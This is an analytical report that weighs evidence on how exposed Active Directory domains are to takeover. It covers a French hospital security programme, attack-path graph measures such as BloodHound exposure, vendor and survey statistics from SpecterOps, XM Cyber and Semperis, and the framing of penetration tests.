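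A candidate was either a regional group of public hospitals or a single legal entity, which could run several sites. For a group to meet the directory target, all of the lead hospital's directories had to score 2. So did the directories of enough other members to bring the total, including the lead hospital, to at least 66% of the group's activity. A lead hospital with 50% of the activity and a partner with 20% could therefore meet the target for the group while the other members stayed at level 1. The 2026 rules also require that no directory in the group have a critical vulnerability, a condition the 2024 briefing does not list.

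### The results

*Programme CaRE* (2026) is a May 2026 presentation by the Agence du numérique en santé, which checks the hospitals' evidence and pays them. It reports 1,181 candidates, or 83% of eligible organisations. Of these candidates, 939 (80%) met the targets by the end of the work phase in June 2025, three months later than planned. The 83% implies about 1,420 eligible organisations, so roughly two-thirds of them took part and met the targets.

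The 939 had to meet every target, and some of the other 242 may have met the directory target but failed on internet exposure or a missing document. At least 80% of candidates therefore met the directory target. This result is firmer than most in this field because ANSSI's checklist was the same for everyone and the agency reviewed the evidence before paying. However, the figure counts organisations, and some of them could have had weak directories in their smaller hospitals.

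The evidence of change over time is weaker. DSIH (2026), a French trade magazine for hospital IT, reports that among more than 1,000 audited establishments, the share with a major AD vulnerability fell by 20 percentage points between May 2024 and February 2025. It does not give the starting or final share. The agency's presentation mentions only a "forte diminution" (sharp fall) in the share with critical vulnerabilities.

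Without those shares, the size of the improvement is unclear. A fall from 95% to 75% would mean that about one affected hospital in five had repaired its directory, while a fall from 25% to 5% would mean that four in five had. DSIH also doesn't define "major" or state whether the figures cover the same hospitals at both dates. If hospitals with better directories joined later, the share would have fallen without any repairs. The fall could also understate the repairs, because hospitals could claim costs going back to January 2023 and some may have made repairs before the first audits in the series.

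InfoGuard's sample allows a rough guess at the starting share. In 63% of its domains, the domain admins included service accounts with never-expiring passwords, the kind of fault that ADS puts at level 1. If French hospitals were similar, more than 60% would have had a major weakness in May 2024 and more than 40% in February 2025. The share would probably have dropped again before the June deadline, since at least 80% of candidates eventually met the directory target. But InfoGuard's clients were mostly not French hospitals, so the true starting share could be well above or below this estimate.

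### Repairs at the Esquirol hospital

Le Ble's thesis gives an example from the Esquirol Hospital Center, where Le Ble worked on the repairs as an intern. The first audit put the directory at level 1 because of four critical faults, despite 94% compliance, a figure that seems to cover only the level 1 checks. The directory also failed 17% of the checks at level 2, 40% at level 3 and 33% at level 4.

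| Level | Main faults | Repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Privileged accounts with never-expiring passwords; privileged accounts open to Kerberoasting; excessive permissions on certificate templates | Random 20-character passwords, changed every six months; fewer privileged accounts; removal of the permissions |
| 2 | Weak password rules; a KRBTGT password more than a year old; excessive rights linked to Microsoft's mail server | Stricter rules; Microsoft's patches; an end to DES |
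| 3 | Objects with the wrong owner; certificates with an obsolete algorithm, often valid for 15 to 30 years; privileged accounts outside Protected Users | A script that corrects owners every evening; new certificates; Protected Users for most privileged accounts |
| 4 | No separation of administrators' accounts by tier | Redesign postponed |

The level 1 repairs mostly involved passwords, permissions and deciding who needed to be an administrator. The hospital found 26 privileged accounts, including one that belonged to an outside supplier, and removed the rights of those that did not need them. Some accounts open to Kerberoasting kept their role and got stronger passwords. ANSSI accepts this repair and it reduces the risk, but a scanner would still count those accounts.

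Higher up, the repairs began to disrupt users' access, which gives a hospital good reason to make them slowly. When the team moved the account that manages single sign-on into Protected Users, nobody could log in to a workstation for an hour. Disabling the RC4 cipher cut some users off from an application server, and Le Ble had not found out why by the time of writing.

Esquirol finished at level 3, one above the target. The two remaining items were moving the last privileged accounts into Protected Users and redesigning the directory around tiers. Le Ble expected the redesign to need more staff than the hospital could spare. One account that ran automated jobs still had access to every object in the directory.

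### How much the improvement proves

The fall DSIH reports took nine months, which is fast when known faults in this field often last for years. The French hospitals had a deadline and funding that depended on their score. A figure from 2023 may therefore already be out of date for a sector that has since had a similar programme.

Hospitals also faced pressures other than money. Hospital accreditation now includes digital security audits, and a ministry instruction in the Bulletin officiel Santé - Protection sociale - Solidarité (2025) covered priority security measures and listed directories and audits among its keywords. None of the published results include a comparison group of similar hospitals outside the programme, so they can't show how much of the fall was due to the payments. ANSSI reports a similar improvement in another subsidised scheme, in which 945 organisations, mostly local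 authorities, went from an average grade of D+ to B. That grade measures general security maturity, and the scheme had no published comparison group either.

The bar was also low, because a directory scores 2 once it has no level 1 faults, however many it has at level 2 and above. Le Ble worries that some hospitals will do only the minimum. The thesis recommends penetration tests to find what such audits miss.

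Hospitals could also satisfy a check without changing the practice that caused the problem. At Esquirol, technicians used domain admin accounts to join new computers to the domain, which made those accounts the computers' owners. The evening script corrects the ownership, as the check requires, but technicians can still use domain admin accounts on workstations, which Microsoft's tier rules forbid. ANSSI also adds checks in response to new attacks, and the Agence du numérique en santé's *FAQ* includes the question of whether the checks would stay fixed until the end of the programme. If ANSSI added level 1 checks during the programme, the published fall would understate the repairs.

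Participation was voluntary, and hospitals needed a security policy, a designated security officer and an earlier external audit to apply. The least organised hospitals were therefore the least likely to take part, and the results don't cover the 17% that stayed out. Take-up was lower in the follow-up round, which was mainly for dialysis providers that the first round had excluded. Only 21 of 81 eligible organisations had validated applications by May 2026, though the extra payment could be zero for some of them.

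Hospitals are also an unusual sector. CERT-FR's *Secteur de la santé* (2024), a threat report from ANSSI's incident response centre, describes tight budgets, few staff and networks that often lack internal barriers. DSIH cites a finding by the Cour des comptes, France's public audit office, that public and non-profit hospitals spent an average of 1.7% of their operating budgets on IT, compared with 9% in banking. Hospital directories may well have started out in worse condition than those of richer sectors, with more problems that were easy to fix.

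It is harder to tell whether better directories have reduced the harm from attacks. The *Rapport Public Observatoire Signalements ISSIS 2025* from CERT Santé, the health sector's incident response team, attributes a continuing fall in incidents that seriously disrupt care partly to CaRE, including its work on directories. CERT Santé belongs to the agency that runs the payments, so its account of the programme's success is not independent. The fall was also already under way in 2024, and the Agence du numérique en santé's *Observatoire des signalements d’incidents de sécurité des systèmes d’information* for that year credited better control of internet exposure, crisis exercises and faster alerts, but did not list directories among the causes. It also noted that weak management of administrator rights kept recurring at the organisations CERT Santé helped after incidents.

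Comparisons with other countries are limited. The American agencies' 2023 list gives no trend. In Switzerland, *Cybersécurité des systèmes d'information hospitaliers* (Castagna, Leisibach and colleagues, 2025) assessed the security of hospital information systems and made recommendations for the health system, but it is a single summary report and can't show change over time.

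## Attack-path graphs: how many users could reach control of the domain

Attack-path software maps the whole directory and searches for routes from ordinary accounts to Tier Zero. This can show how many of an organisation's users could combine faults to take over the domain, which configuration scans and the French audits can't show because they check faults one at a time. The best-known program is BloodHound, which penetration testers have used since 2016. SpecterOps maintains the free version and has sold a commercial one, BloodHound Enterprise, since 2021.

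### How a directory becomes a graph

BloodHound reads the directory's accounts, computers, groups and permissions, and collects data on who is logged in where. It represents each account, computer and group as a point on a graph, and draws an arrow from one point to another when the first gives control over the second. Direction matters because a domain admin controls every employee's laptop, but most laptops give no control over a domain admin.

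The graph has three main kinds of arrow. A membership arrow runs from an account to a group, because a member can use all the group's rights. An administrator arrow runs from an account or group to a computer it administers. A login arrow runs from a computer to the person logged in to it, because whoever controls the computer can steal that person's credentials from its memory. If an employee belongs to a group that administers a server, and a domain admin is logged in to that server, the three arrows form an attack path from the employee to the domain admin.

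An ordinary access review would list the same facts separately, and none would look alarming. SpecterOps' *State of Attack Path Management* (2025) describes networks in which every user was an administrator of every workstation, sometimes for years. Nobody had noticed because the employees never used the right. Nested groups make such rights hard to see. Kohler (2022), in *Yes, Active Directory Attack Paths are THIS Bad for Everyone*, mentions an extreme case in which 31 entries on a list of administrators covered 733,415 users.

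BloodHound has added many other arrows over the years, including ones for faulty certificate templates and links to Microsoft's cloud identity system. Each addition can reveal paths that already existed, so a rise in the number of exposed users from one year to the next may come from changes in the software rather than in the network.

### The identity snowball

The idea is older than BloodHound. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) introduced the term "identity snowball attack" for an intrusion in which the attacker takes over one machine, steals the identities of the accounts logged in there, uses them to take over other machines those accounts administer, and repeats the process from each new machine. The three Microsoft researchers knew of no such attack inside a large company at the time, but wanted to know how far one could spread.

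They built a graph of one unnamed organisation from its group memberships, administrator rights and eight and a half days of logins in March 2007. The graph had 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts, 62,725 groups and about 4.5 million arrows. They then picked 1,000 machines at random from those with at least one login in that period. From 981 of them, an attacker could reach more than 1,000 other machines.

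That result depends on how the graph treats logins, which are temporary. Dunagan and colleagues kept every login in the graph permanently, on the assumption that people return to the same machines. They also tried the opposite assumption, that no login recurs and an attacker can use each one only at the moment it happens. Even then, an attacker starting from a typical machine could take over more than 700 others within a day and more than 1,000 within four days, so short-lived logins slowed the spread but didn't stop it. Both calculations assume that administrator rights are enough to take over a machine, although the researchers acknowledge that firewalls and separated networks would sometimes prevent this.

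Their software also proposed repairs, and the researchers accepted those that seemed unlikely to stop anyone from working. After one round of repairs, 453 of 1,000 sampled machines could still reach more than 1,000 others, and after ten rounds 41 could. They attribute the sharp first drop to just nine changes that took administrator rights away from very large groups. But when they removed such rights from 167 large groups and changed nothing else, about half the sampled machines could still start a large snowball. Much of the remaining danger came from powerful accounts that logged in to too many machines.

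The study discloses more of its data and assumptions than most, but it covers one organisation almost 20 years ago. It also counts machines from which an attack could spread widely, not users who could reach Tier Zero.

### Exposure, and how one permission can change it

Exposure is the share of accounts from which at least one directed path leads to Tier Zero:

exposure = (accounts with a path to Tier Zero) ÷ (all accounts considered)

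To calculate it, a program starts at Tier Zero and follows the arrows backwards, marking every account it reaches. It doesn't have to count the paths, because one path from an account is enough. BloodHound Enterprise reports its overall result as a percentage of this kind, according to *SpecterOps BloodHound Enterprise*, a product description from Risky Business.

Suppose a domain has 1,000 ordinary users. Thirty of them are in a help desk group that can reset a domain admin's password. Nobody else has a path to control of the domain, so exposure is 3%. A technician then gives the group of all users administrator rights on a print server where a domain admin is logged in. Every user now has a path through that server to the domain admin, so exposure rises to 100%.

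| State of the domain | Users with a path | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 30 | 3% |
| All users administer the print server, with a domain admin logged in | 1,000 | 100% |
| The permission remains, but the domain admin has logged out | 30 | 3% |
| The technician removes the permission | 30 | 3% |

The difference between 3% and 100% is a single arrow. A company with 100% exposure may therefore need only one small repair to reach a low figure, while a company with 40% may have hundreds of unrelated paths that take a year to clear. The third row is falsely reassuring, because exposure will return to 100% the next time a domain admin logs in to the server.

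Exposure doesn't measure the length or difficulty of a path, or the risk of detection. A user whose only path is almost certain to fail counts the same as one who could take control in a minute. Exposure would still be 100% if the users had to pass through 12 machines to reach the domain admin. The help-desk workers need only one action, but the domain admin will notice when the old password stops working. On the print server, security software might block an attempt to steal credentials and alert the company.

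The number of paths is an even worse guide. Kohler writes that an organisation with about 1,000 computers typically has "millions, if not billions" of attack paths. The counts get this large because the options at each step multiply. If a group containing all 1,000 users administered five servers, and four domain admins were logged in to each, there would be 1,000 × 5 × 4 = 20,000 paths. Removing the group's rights on those five servers would eliminate all of them.

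### SpecterOps's 70% and 95%

SpecterOps claims that over 70% of users in an average domain have a path to Tier Zero and that 95% of Fortune 1000 organisations have attack paths. Both claims are widely repeated, but neither appears in the company's early articles. The 2021 article in which Kohler assured customers that it was "this bad for everyone" has no prevalence figures. His 2022 version adds only the counts of paths and the case of the 733,415 users.

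The 95% claim goes back at least to a July 2024 product overview from SpecterOps (2024). SpecterOps' *BloodHound Enterprise*, a data sheet from early 2025, includes both claims but gives no source, sample size or date for the data. The data sheet's 2026 edition repeats them, with footnotes for the firm's experience, client work and research team but none for the percentages.

*From Access to Attack Paths* (Atkinson, 2025), a sponsored article by SpecterOps's chief technology officer, gives the most detail. Atkinson writes that every BloodHound Enterprise deployment to date had at least one unprivileged identity with a path to critical resources, and that on average 70% of unprivileged users had a path to a high-value target. These figures appear to come from SpecterOps's own customers, but he doesn't say how many there were, how large they were or when the firm measured them.

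The 70% could depend heavily on when customers were measured. SpecterOps says customers often cut their exposure by more than 30% in the first 30 days, and that one had removed every path to Tier Zero about six months after the product's launch. If the 70% describes new customers, it shows networks before repairs. If it also includes customers who have used the product for years, those customers probably started with higher figures.

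Atkinson's target is also broader than the one in the data sheets. His high-value targets include administrators of cloud platforms and business-critical systems, while the data sheets refer to Tier Zero and "control over the enterprise". A payroll server can be critical to a business without giving anyone control of the domain. If both documents use the same measurement, one of them describes it wrongly.

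The same average can also come from very different distributions. Ten equally large domains would average 70.9% if each had that exposure, or if seven had an exposure of 100% and three had 3%. The uneven case is at least plausible, because one careless permission for all users, as in the print server example, can easily raise a domain's exposure to 100%. SpecterOps has published no distribution with the figure.

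Atkinson then treats the average as a probability, writing that an attacker who phishes a random user has a "seven out of 10 chance" of going on to compromise the whole enterprise. This would be true only if every path worked every time. Suppose each user's path had three steps, and an attacker had an 80% chance of completing each one without being stopped. The chance of completing the path would be 0.8³, or 51%, and the chance of compromising the enterprise from a random user would be 70% of that, or about 36%. The 80% is invented, and an attacker with several paths to try would do better.

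The 95% claim is harder to assess because SpecterOps doesn't say how it could know about 950 of America's 1,000 largest companies. One guess is that it combined the share of those companies that use AD with its experience that every customer has a path. The claim also requires only one path per company, so a company with 50,000 users counts even if only one of them can reach Tier Zero. A company may also count because of which accounts it lists as Tier Zero. If a backup administrator can take over the domain but isn't on the list, that administrator has an attack path, and adding the account to the list removes it.

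Later sources repeat both claims without some of their context. TechTarget's *BloodHound Enterprise* (2025), a listing for the product, introduces the 95% figure with "Research shows". The 70% that Ngo attributes to "surveyed networks" comes from Atkinson's article, so it is not independent confirmation. Ngo's wording also obscures that the networks belonged to SpecterOps's customers. The figure may well be accurate for those customers, but they are not a sample of companies in general.

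### Dead ends and choke points in XM Cyber's data

XM Cyber, a competitor of SpecterOps, publishes more detailed figures. Its *The State of Exposure Management in 2024* (2024) draws on attack-path assessments of its customers during 2023. The Cyentia Institute, a research firm, analysed the anonymised data, which makes the calculations more trustworthy, but the sample still consists of XM Cyber's customers.

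The report doesn't give the number of organisations it covers, but it is probably 162, because the percentages in its tables of attack techniques match whole numbers out of 162. For example, 4.32% is 7 of 162 and 95.1% is 154 of 162. A sample of 162 is respectable but far smaller than the report's "hundreds of thousands" of assessments might suggest.

XM Cyber uses "exposure" differently, to mean a single account, machine or other item that is open to a particular attack technique. The median organisation had about 15,000 of these, called weak points here. About 74% were dead ends, and only about 2% either affected critical assets directly or lay on choke points, where many paths to those assets meet. AD accounted for 80% of all weak points but only a third of those that put critical assets at risk.

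A 74% share of dead ends is consistent with the claim that 70% of users have a path, because the first figure is a share of weak points and the second is a share of users. If the company in the print server example also had 99 careless permissions that led nowhere, 99% of its careless permissions would be dead ends, but all of its users would still have a path.

XM Cyber found that an attacker inside an office network could reach 62% of critical assets in one step and 80% in four. These are the systems that matter most to the business, and many are not in Tier Zero. The figures also don't measure how many ordinary users could start such an attack. More relevantly, 79% of organisations had credentials for highly privileged AD accounts stored on more than one machine. Stealing such credentials can be the last step of a path, but the report has no figure for how often ordinary users could take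 over the machines that held them.

Choke points were about 20 times as common, relative to other weak points, in the organisations with the worst security scores as in those with the best. XM Cyber bases these scores on the number and complexity of attack paths, which explains part of the gap. Even so, the gap is a reason to doubt that an average describes a typical network. XM Cyber also has a commercial interest in the findings, since it sells software that identifies the 2% of weak points to repair first.

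### One real university directory

Academic researchers rarely get access to a real directory graph. Dunagan and colleagues studied only one organisation because the data is "a map for how to compromise these machines", and intruders could use any graph a company published. *ADSynth* (Nguyen, Falkner and Nguyen, 2024) stated that no realistic AD dataset was publicly available.

They did have access to the directory of one unnamed university, with about 100,000 points, 1.2 million arrows and 30,000 users, and used it to check ADSynth, a program that generates artificial directories. They report that about 0.02% of regular users had a path to domain admin, which would be about six people in a directory of 30,000 users. It is unclear from their wording whether the percentage describes the university's directory or the artificial network that "closely mirrors" it.

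SpecterOps's 70% is 3,500 times the university's figure. Some of the gap probably comes from definitions, because the university figure counts only paths to domain admins, while Atkinson also counts paths to other important systems. The researchers may also have included fewer kinds of arrow or had less complete login data, and the university may have been well run. One university's figure can't disprove an average across many companies, but it shows that a large directory can have very low exposure. A count of organisations with attack paths would include both this university and a company with 100% exposure.

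The university had few paths, and more than 80% of the shortest ones to domain admin passed through certain choke points. Removing a few permissions there would have cut most of those paths, as the first round of repairs did in the 2009 study.

### Artificial directories and their calibration

Without real data, most researchers test their defences on artificial graphs. DBCreator, a tool from BloodHound's developers, generates a directory with a chosen number of computers. *Defending Active Directory by Combining Neural Network based Dynamic Program* (2022) used it to create a network of 500 computers, with 1,493 points, 3,456 arrows and seven domain admins. The study used only membership, administrator and login arrows, so its networks had no certificate faults or password-reset rights.

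ADSimulator, another generator, lets researchers set the numbers of users, trusts and other features. For *Catch Me if You Can* (2023), Ngo, Guo and Nguyen adjusted it to resemble an unnamed university's real network at 10% and 100% of its size. Hung Nguyen also co-wrote the ADSynth paper, so both projects may have used the same directory, in which case much of this research is based on a single real network.

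Nguyen and colleagues criticise both older generators for assigning permissions at random. Real administrators usually follow some plan, even if they make exceptions. ADSynth therefore begins with a tidy directory based on guidelines from Microsoft and other experts, with administrators, servers and ordinary users in separate tiers. It then adds two kinds of error: powerful accounts that log in to less protected machines, and ordinary users who have rights over more protected ones. The person running the program chooses how many of each to add.

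With few errors, the result resembled the university in several respects. It had 0.012% of the possible arrows, compared with 0.008% at the university, and the busiest users in both had about 20 logins. But most people at the university used one or two machines, while many of ADSynth's users were logged in to far more. Extra logins give an attacker more credentials to steal, so this could affect the number of attack paths.

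The choice of generator can change how hard a network appears to defend. A program that picks out the most useful permissions to remove typically needed about 600 removals to eliminate the shortest attack paths in the other artificial networks, but only 29 in the low-error ADSynth network, similar to the result for the real university. Removing permissions may therefore be practical in a real network even if it looks impractical in a randomly generated one.

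None of these generators can show how common attack paths are in real organisations. Whoever runs ADSynth sets the error rates, so 70% exposure in a generated network is a result of those settings. Calibrating ADSynth for companies in general would require error rates from many real directories, but vendors that hold such data publish only averages.

Login data is scarce too. Ngo, Guo and Nguyen (2024), in *Optimizing Cyber Response Time on Temporal Active Directory Networks Using Decoys*, add login records from other organisations' datasets to artificial directories. This makes the timing of the logins realistic, but the people and machines in the records have no real connection to the permissions in the directory.

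A company that has mapped its own directory can avoid this problem by building a test network from the map. SpecterOps' *LudusHound* (2025) describes a tool that does this, using BloodHound data from a live network to reproduce its permissions and attack paths. SpecterOps developed it because most test networks are generic, such as one domain and a couple of workstations, and rarely include the nested groups, excessive permissions and active logins of a real company.

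## Surveys of administrators and security staff

Surveys of the people who run Active Directory can reveal things that scans don't record, such as why known faults stay in place. Musich (2021), in *The Rise of Active Directory Exploits*, asked 250 IT professionals and executives what made AD faults hard to fix. The most common answer, from 46%, was the effort of keeping systems running during repairs, and 38% said they lacked a clear view of the faults.

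Surveys are a much weaker guide to how many networks are exposed, because the answers depend on who replies and what they know. Security vendors have still used them to produce some of the most widely repeated figures in this field.

### The 2025 Purple Knight survey

Semperis, which sells AD protection, surveys users of its free scanner, Purple Knight. The company's *2025 Purple Knight Report* (2025) gives an average score of 61 out of 100 for respondents' first scans, down from 72 in 2023. Government had the lowest sector average, at 46, and healthcare the highest, at 66. Organisations with 2,001 to 5,000 employees averaged 52, while those with more than 10,000 averaged 73.

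Scores were lowest in the AD infrastructure category, which includes several checks on certificate services. Jake Hildreth, a Semperis consultant, says in the report that when he scans a client's directory "there's always a finding about certificates". InfoGuard reports on two certificate template faults and found each in fewer than 10% of domains. Both can be true because a finding may be much less serious than a template that lets an employee log in as a domain admin. The category's low rank does not show how common the dangerous certificate faults are, because the category also covers other checks and Semperis gives no average score for it.

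Semperis invited only "nearly 100 verified Purple Knight power users" to complete an online questionnaire and gave each respondent a $50 gift card. It does not say how many replied. Respondents reported their own scores, and Semperis had no scans to check them against because, according to the FAQ in its *2023 Purple Knight Report*, the scanner never sends results to the company.

About 70% of respondents worked in organisations with 2,000 or fewer employees. At most 30 worked in larger organisations, which Semperis divides into three size bands. If those respondents were evenly spread across the bands, the averages of 52 for mid-sized organisations and 73 for the largest would each come from ten people or fewer. The nine sector averages also come from small samples, with at most about 11 people per sector on average.

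Power users are also an unusual group, and as with SpecterOps's customers, nobody can tell whether their networks are better or worse than average.

### How fewer than 100 people became 45,000 organisations

Semperis published the scores in a press release without the sample size or method. It also wrote there that more than 45,000 organisations had downloaded Purple Knight, although the figure in the report is 45,000 users. Harme (2025), in *Mid-size firms, government trail in hybrid identity security*, then wrote that the assessment used data from over 45,000 organisations, which overstated the sample by a factor of at least 450.

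Other outlets made different mistakes. Enterprise Security Tech's *Purple Knight Report 2025* said Semperis had analysed thousands of scans. It also credited "global shipping and IT firms" with gains of up to 61 points, apparently because the press release quotes employees of two such firms, though neither mentions a gain. SecurityBuzz's *Purple Knight Report Exposes Troubling Gaps in Hybrid Identity Security* described "real-world assessments across nearly 100 organizations", which is closer, but that is roughly the number of people Semperis invited. SecurityBrief New Zealand's *Hybrid identity security scores decline as vulnerabilities rise* (2025) correctly described an online survey, but dated the average of 72 to the previous year, which makes the decline look twice as fast.

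The improvement figure has also come to be treated as an established result. Respondents reported an average rise of 21 points from their first score to their best. This comparison can never show a decline, and it counts a directory that improved and then slipped back as a success. Yet *Strengthening Federal Identity Security with Semperis Purple Knight*, a paper for American government agencies, describes the rise as a gain that organisations following the scanner's advice "have demonstrated".

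### Why the largest organisations went from worst to best

Results for particular groups have changed a lot between editions. The 2022 figures here come from Global Security Mag's *Semperis announces research into the Active Directory security posture of organisations* (2022), which gives an average for "large organisations" without defining the term.

| Group | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
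| All respondents | 68 | 72 | 61 |
| More than 10,000 employees | 64 ("large") | 63 | 73 |
| 5,001–9,999 | – | 70 | 56 |
| 2,001–5,000 | – | 69 | 52 |
| 501–2,000 | – | 73 | 54 |
| Up to 500 | – | 74 | 68 |
| Government | 70 | 72 | 46 |
| Public infrastructure | 71 | 71 | 64 |
| Healthcare | 63 | 73 | 66 |
| Transport | 64 | 71 | 57 |
| Insurance | 55 | 66 | 58 |

These averages probably don't describe organisations in general. If they did, the largest organisations would have improved by 10 points in two years, while every other size band worsened by 6 to 19 points and government by 26. Directories rarely change that fast without a campaign like the French hospital programme, and it is hard to think of a cause that would improve the largest organisations' directories while worsening those of slightly smaller ones.

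Sampling is a more likely explanation. If individual scores typically differ from the average by about 15 points, an average of ten people has a margin of error of about 9 points, and the difference between two such averages has a margin of about 13. The largest organisations' gain is within that margin. The drop in government's score is larger, but a change in who answered could still explain it, for example if the 2023 respondents came mostly from national agencies and the 2025 ones from small towns. Some groups were tiny even in 2023, when Semperis had 156 respondents. Insurance companies, which scored lowest that year, made up 3% of respondents, or about five people.

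Purple Knight also became stricter, growing from more than 100 checks in Semperis' *2022 Purple Knight Report* (2022) to more than 150 in 2023 and more than 185 in 2025. The extra checks may account for part of the overall fall, but they don't explain the rise among the largest organisations.

Healthcare rose from second-lowest of the reported sectors in 2022 to highest in 2025, but its score increased by only three points. Its rank changed mainly because the scores for government, public infrastructure and transport fell.

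In SC Magazine's *Security pros barely get a passing grade on Active Directory security*, an executive at another security firm attributed healthcare's low score in 2022 to acquisitions and very old systems. Semperis's chief technologist for the Americas attributed its high score in 2025 to strict regulation. Semperis also blamed mergers and old configurations when the largest organisations scored worst, and credited their greater resources when they scored best. These explanations may all be partly true, but they don't show that the differences are real, because plausible explanations were available for opposite results.

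Even the overall trend is uncertain. The 2022 report gave that year's average as 68, and Crockett, writing for Semperis, gave about the same figure, but the 2023 report restated it as 61 without explanation. If the 2022 average was 68, scores rose slightly and then fell to a new low. If it was 61, they rose by 11 points and then fell back to 61.

The size of the 2022 sample is also doubtful. Global Security Mag and SC Magazine both mention 1,000 IT and security leaders. At the time, the scanner had a little over 5,000 downloads, so about one user in five would have had to take part. Semperis had 156 respondents a year later, when the scanner had more than 20,000 downloads.

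### The claim that half of organisations suffered an attack

Security firms and academic papers often repeat that half of all organisations have suffered an attack on AD and that 40% of the attacks succeeded. Both figures come from Musich's 2021 survey for Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), an industry analyst firm. All 250 respondents worked in organisations with at least 1,000 employees and, according to EMA's webinar page for *The Rise of Active Directory Exploits*, all were in North America. The page lists Attivo Networks and Tenable as sponsors, and both sold products to protect AD.

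Musich's published summary includes many of the survey questions but not the ones that produced these two figures, so it is unclear what counted as an attack. One respondent might have counted a burst of guessed passwords, which large organisations face constantly, while another counted only an intruder who had taken over a privileged account. Some respondents will also have missed attacks, since 25% named detecting live attacks as their hardest problem.

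It is also unclear what the 40% is a share of. Attivo's press release, reproduced in CIO Influence's *Research Finds Attackers Targeting Active Directory*, reports that 50% of organisations experienced an attack, "with over 40% indicating the attack was successful". This most naturally means 40% of the 125 organisations that were attacked, which is 50 organisations, or 20% of the sample. But Crandall, then Attivo's chief security advocate, writes in *New EMA Research Confirms Active Directory Is Under Attack* that over 40% said attackers had breached their AD. If she means 40% of all respondents, that is 100 organisations. Semperis' *New EMA Research Highlights the Rise of Active Directory Exploits* gives a third version, that more than 40% of the attacks succeeded. This can't be converted into a number of organisations, because one organisation can suffer many attacks.

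Later versions of the claim left out the survey's limits. CrowdStrike's *Attackers Set Sights on Active Directory* cites no source and adds that the attacks succeeded because of "poor Active Directory hygiene". *HADES* (Liu, Bao and colleagues, 2024), an academic paper on detecting AD attacks, extends the claim to "half of organizations worldwide", citing a repost of Semperis's article and a CrowdStrike blog post. NCC Group's *Identity Crisis* (November 2024) states, without a source, that about half of the organisations that rely on AD had experienced an attack "in the last two years". If the figure comes from EMA's survey, it covers roughly 2019 to 2021 rather than 2022 to 2024.

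The same survey is the source of the claim that penetration testers exploit AD weaknesses 82% of the time. According to Musich, 20% of the organisations, or about 50, had internal testers who worked on AD. Of these, 68% had tried to exploit weaknesses in it, and 82% of those, or about 28 out of 34, had succeeded. A result from so few organisations is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 66% and 92%.

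Semperis puts the share of organisations with internal testers at 29%, which would raise the 34 to about 49. Crandall applies the 68% to all organisations, which would raise the count to 170. The figure may also be the source of the claim in Ngo's thesis that testers fully compromised up to 82% of assessed networks. But EMA asked only whether the testers had succeeded "in exploiting Active Directory exposures", so someone who cracked the password of a minor service account could truthfully have answered yes.

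### SpecterOps's survey of large organisations

SpecterOps' *Trends in Identity Attack Path Management* has a larger sample and describes its method more clearly. The research firm Omdia surveyed 518 IT and security managers for SpecterOps in January 2025. All were at director level or above, worked in organisations with at least 10,000 employees, and had some say in security or directory decisions. More than three-quarters were in the United States or Canada.

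Most of the questions concerned budgets, priorities and products. Nearly 60% of respondents said their organisation had increased spending on identity security in the past year. Only 21% said it had fully implemented attack path management software, the kind SpecterOps sells, and another 38% were evaluating it. Yet 48% said they used such software to secure their directory, and 53% to discover attack paths. Some may have counted a free version or a partial installation, but the figure for product use still depended heavily on how the question was worded.

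Every respondent reported at least one security incident in the previous 12 months, but the published chart has no line for "none", so respondents may not have had that option. Ransomware was the most common incident, reported by 49%. Only 12% reported lateral movement, in which an intruder spreads between machines, so at least three-quarters of those who reported ransomware did not report lateral movement. Some organisations may have stopped the ransomware on a single machine, but many directors probably did not know how the intruder had moved or did not tick every box that applied.

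Ten percent of respondents, or about 52 organisations, reported "domain escalation", the survey answer closest to AD takeover. SpecterOps does not define the term. If it means that an intruder gained control of a domain, the figure is a rough estimate, based on managers' recollections, of how often that happened to large organisations in one year. It excludes organisations with an attack path that no intruder used.

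The published questions don't cover whether ordinary users could reach Tier Zero, so the survey neither supports nor contradicts SpecterOps's claim that 95% of Fortune 1000 organisations have attack paths. The company asked 109 users of attack-path software to name the most concerning path they had found. Cloud misconfigurations were the most common answer, at 28%, and 22% chose excessive permissions. Each respondent picked only one answer, so an organisation whose respondent chose cloud misconfigurations could also have had excessive permissions.

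### What an average score says about paths to domain admin

Even accurate scores from a random sample of organisations would not show how many had a path to domain admin. Suppose one company fails dozens of minor checks and scores 50, but none of its ordinary users has a path. Another scores 90, but has one serious fault that lets every employee reset a domain admin's password. Their average score is 70, and it could be the same if both companies had a path or neither did.

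Semperis calls a score of 61 "a failing grade" and 72 "a low C grade", labels borrowed from school marking. Its survey reports do not compare scores with the results of penetration tests or attack-path maps, so there is no basis for concluding that a company scoring 61 is more likely to lose control of its domain than one scoring 72.

The average score suggests that people who run Purple Knight usually find a lot to fix, which agrees with the data collected by the PingCastle tool. An organisation can also use its score to track its progress, as long as it accounts for new checks added to the scanner.

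Counts of particular faults would be more informative. The 2023 Semperis report lists several common ones, including accounts outside the default groups that have the right to copy the domain's password database, but it gives no count of how many of the 156 respondents had found that fault.

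## Penetration tests and incident investigations: paths that someone followed

Scans, maps and surveys don't establish whether someone could actually get from an ordinary account to control of the domain. Penetration testers find out by trying, one network at a time. Incident investigators reconstruct what real intruders did, and intruders, unlike testers, aren't limited by a contract.

Published success rates vary widely. Testers at one firm found they could take over every company they tested from the inside, while another firm's software took over about seven domains for every hundred tests. Much of this gap would remain even if both firms tested the same networks, because their tests work differently.

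### What the contract settles

Before an internal test, the client and the tester agree which systems the tester may attack, what the tester must leave alone and how many days the test will last. They also agree on a starting point, which may be a meeting-room network socket and no account, an ordinary employee's account, or a company laptop with all its security software running. The client decides whether its own security staff know about the test, and whether they may lock the tester out as they would an intruder.

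In an assumed-breach test, the tester typically gets an ordinary account on the first morning. Black Hills Information Security's *Why You Got Hacked* (2025), a summary of the American firm's recent tests, contrasts this with most internal tests, in which testers must obtain an account themselves. Real intruders often start with an account too. Rapid7 (2026), another security firm, attributes 43.9% of the incidents it handled in 2025 to valid accounts without multi-factor authentication (MFA), a second login check such as a code on a phone. It also reports that the access criminals sold most often was "Domain User", the level of an ordinary employee, so an intruder can buy the same starting position.

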